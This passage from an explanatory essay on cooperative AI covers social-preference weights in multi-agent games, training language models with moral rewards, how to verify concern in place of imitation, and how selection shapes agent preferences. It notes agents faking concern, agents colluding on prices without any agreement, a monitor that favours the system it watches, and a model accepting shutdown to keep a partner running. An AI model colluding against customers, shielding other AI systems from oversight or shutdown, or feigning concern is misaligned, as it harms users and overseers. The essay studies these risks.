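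These results show that designers can build social preferences that work in a particular game, but not yet how to build an agent whose concern works everywhere. Mohamed and colleagues tuned the weights separately for each game and group size. The inequity-averse design that did well in Clean Up failed when agents could see only part of the map, because they misjudged who was ahead and reacted to inequalities that did not exist.

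### Training language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied a similar idea to Gemma2-2b, a small Google language model. They trained it on repeated prisoner's dilemmas with different moral rewards. One penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, which teaches a rule. Another rewarded it for the players' combined payoff, which corresponds to w = 1. A model that had first learned to play selfishly could unlearn this, but only some of the new behaviour carried over to four other games.

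*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games resembled the training games too closely to show that the model had learned a general moral outlook. Tennant and colleagues themselves warn that a model's apparent values may be mimicry. Their result on unlearning also suggests that concern may not last. If training can remove a selfish strategy, an owner with access to the model can probably use it to remove a generous one.

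Ordinary models can't be relied on to show concern for others' welfare. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language-model agents in repeated social dilemmas with an explicit moral context, and the agents often abandoned the moral choice, particularly when it lowered their own payoff.

### Agents that care about the same result

Even if developers succeed in giving two agents nearly the same goal, this may not help at all, as Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) show in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. In their example, two agents each provide one part of a service and choose that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and both agents value its overall quality. But the agent that chose the lower quality also gets a bonus of 4, which the two split if they chose the same quality.

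If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. If A drops to 6, overall quality falls to 6, but A collects the whole bonus and gets 10, while B gets 6. If both choose 6, each gets 8, and either can get 9 by dropping to 5. The same incentive to undercut exists at every level above 0. When both choose 0, each gets 2 and neither can gain by raising its quality alone, so this is the only equilibrium.

A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 7, but an agent gains by undercutting whenever half the bonus exceeds one step in quality. Any bonus, however small, is therefore enough if the steps are fine enough. Conitzer's slides *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* give a version in which quality runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, the bonus is 22, and the agents end up with 11 each instead of 111.

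Conitzer asks in the slides whether giving agents prosocial inclinations is a genuine solution or wishful thinking. In this game it is a partial solution, provided that the agents care about each other and not just about the service. If A drops from 7 to 6, it gains 1 and B loses 3, so A will stay at 7 if its concern weight w is above 1/3. But two moderately kind agents could still be stuck with the worst service, because both choosing 0 remains an equilibrium for any w below 1. An agent that raised its quality alone would lose its half of the bonus, which is 2, and the other agent would gain only that 2.

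Conitzer and Oesterheld offer another reading of the game, in which each agent is perfectly loyal to a different group of people and the groups' interests conflict slightly. AI companies sell something close to this, and agents that are each loyal to their own customer could still leave all the customers badly off.

Concern can create a bad equilibrium where selfish agents would have only a good one. Caragiannis and colleagues, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that altruism can make congestion worse. To illustrate, suppose drivers A and B each live beside a different narrow lane, which takes 10 minutes for one car and 20 minutes each for two. Either driver can use the other's lane, but the detour adds 15 minutes. If each is using the other's lane, both trips take 25 minutes. By returning to its own lane, A would save 5 minutes but delay B by 10. A selfish driver would switch, B would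 then do the same, and both would get home in 10 minutes. If both drivers had w above 1/2, each would stay in the other's lane to spare the other the delay, and both trips would still take 25 minutes.

They could fix this problem with one phone call, and most social dilemmas are not like it. But both examples show that kind agents also need a way to coordinate.

### Telling concern from imitation

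Huang and colleagues want agents to offer their partners proof of concern, and that proof would not have to be perfect. Suppose nearly all agents care about others and deal only with partners that pass a test of concern. Every caring agent passes, and an imitator passes with probability f. An imitator gets 3 when it passes and, say, 1 when it fails, for an average of 1 + 2f. A caring agent gets about 2, so it does better than an imitator only if the test catches more than half of imitators. If an imitator that passed got 11 instead of 3, the test would have to catch more than nine in ten.

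The caring agents must also act on the result. An agent with w above 1/2 would cooperate whatever the result, so its owner may have to choose its partners. Alternatively, a designer could make the agent's concern conditional, as inequity aversion does.

Reading the code of a very short program can be enough to tell what it will do, but the code of a language-model agent doesn't show how the model will choose. It can show which model the agent calls, what tools it has and whether it checks a partner's record.

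The prompt is easier to understand. It can reveal that an owner has told the agent to maximise its own payoff, an instruction that had a large effect in Huang and colleagues' tests. But the absence of such an instruction is weak evidence of concern for others, because training can also make an agent self-interested, and a partner who read only the prompt would not see this. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) made GPT-4o consistently self-interested by training it further on a small set of artificial examples. Owners also have good reasons to keep prompts private, since a prompt may contain the highest price an agent is willing to pay.

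An inspector with access to the model's internal numbers could confirm that it is the same model that passed earlier tests. This would stop an owner from secretly replacing it, but it would not show what the model wants. Researchers could look for internal patterns that accompany deception or regard for a partner, but to interpret these patterns they need cases where they already know the motive. A pattern that holds in small trades also might not hold when the model could gain a fortune. For now, inspection seems better at catching some impostors than at proving that an agent cares.

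### What selection favours

Even real concern may disappear if agents that have it do worse than agents that don't. Companies drop software that loses money, much as natural selection removes organisms that leave few offspring.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences would survive if agents meet in pairs, cannot see each other's preferences, and the preferences of higher earners spread. They concluded that the survivors would combine self-interest with a kind of morality based on Immanuel Kant's principle that we should act only as we could want everyone to act. Such an agent puts some weight on its own payoff and the rest, the moral weight, on what it would get if its partner acted as it does. In the running example, it cooperates if the moral weight is above 1/2.

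Selection favours a moral weight equal to what Alger and Weibull call the index of assortativity, which is how much more likely agents of a rare type are to meet their own type than other agents are to meet that type. Suppose the index is 1/4, and a few selfish agents enter a population of cooperators. A selfish agent meets another selfish agent a quarter of the time and gets 1, and meets a cooperator the rest of the time and gets 3. It averages 2.5, more than the cooperators' 2, so selfish agents spread. They would fail to spread only if the index were above 1/2. A moral weight of 1/4 supports cooperation only when the recipient gains more than four times what the helper loses.

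If agents meet entirely at random, the index is zero and pure self-interest survives. Alger and Weibull, in the 2012 working paper version of *Homo Moralis*, contrast this with models where agents can see each other's preferences, in which selection usually favours something other than self-interest. Reliable verification could therefore help concern to last as well as protect it from exploitation. But the preferences that do well when others can see them are not always kind, because being known for spite can also be an advantage.

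Popularity alone does not give AI agents a high index, even though copies of a popular model will often meet. If a model makes up 80% of a market and agents meet at random, its copies and its rivals both meet it 80% of the time, so the index is zero. The index would rise if a platform matched similar agents with each other, or if users preferred partners running the same model as their own.

The theorem also gives less support to the case for concern than it may seem to, because Alger and Weibull's moral agent does not value its partner's welfare. It weighs how well it would do itself if everyone behaved as it does, which is closer to following a rule. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, built a similar motive into learning agents by rewarding them partly for how well they would do against themselves. These rewards increased cooperation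 among agents that were unsure how far their interests conflicted.

Selection can also act on groups. Hughes and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Jane Wang and others in which altruistic motives did not evolve in Clean Up when each agent's success depended only on its own rewards. These motives could evolve when group members' success was linked. A company would create such a link if it kept or replaced whole teams of agents based on team results, but not if it ranked agents individually. The rules agents play under also matter, as CoopEval's simulated selection showed.

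### Concern for whom?

A company that selects agents for loyalty to their team may get agents that cooperate against everyone else. Suppose the two players in the running example are sellers, and cooperating means keeping the price high. Each seller that does so gives up 1 and gives its competitor 2, but costs customers 1.5. If the sellers' agents give each other's welfare a weight w above 1/2 and give customers' welfare no weight, both will keep prices high. They can do this without a secret agreement, so a regulator won't find one. If they also gave customers' welfare weight w, keeping the price high would be worth −1 + 2w − 1.5w to each of them. This is negative for any w up to 1, so they would compete.

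Lu and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-4o in a simulated market with two sellers. When prompts implicitly encouraged collusion, ordinary GPT-4o, which had been too cooperative in their other games, set the highest prices, close to the monopoly price. A version trained to be self-interested charged less, and a version trained on Alger and Weibull's moral preferences charged the least. When prompts stressed competition, the moral version priced below the normal competitive level.

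The moral version's low prices are welcome but puzzling. A seller looking for the price that would earn it the most if both sellers charged it would choose the monopoly price. The moral version must have learned something in training other than the formula applied to the two sellers, perhaps a broader idea of fairness that included customers. Counting on that to happen again would be risky.

Conitzer and Oesterheld note that some proposals for AI safety rely on competition between AI systems. For example, people might use one system to report another's mistakes, and a monitor that cared more about the other system than about its users would do this poorly. Perrault and Wilder observed that Claude Fable 5.1 was willing to accept its own shutdown to keep a partner running. That willingness would be less reassuring if people needed to switch the partner off.

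Giving everyone equal weight avoids this favouritism, but customers may not want an agent that does so. Lu and colleagues also asked their trained agents about self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives. Both the self-interested and the moral versions approved of such cars, but only the self-interested version became less willing to buy one when family members would be riding in it. Many people would probably prefer the self-interested version to act for them.

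People who agree on whose welfare counts can still disagree about how to add it up. In Clean Up, the most productive of Mohamed and colleagues' groups collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest member got none, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Another group collected about 12% fewer, but each member got about 270 and members shared the cleaning equally. An agent that maximises the total would prefer the first group, though most people would probably prefer the second.

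Leaving the decision to the models would not settle it. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested 15 language models on dilemmas about whom to help and found consistent preferences that differed from those of both ordinary people and moral theorists. Developers also cannot easily satisfy every view at once, because *MoralReason* found that training a model towards one moral framework made its choices fit other frameworks less well.
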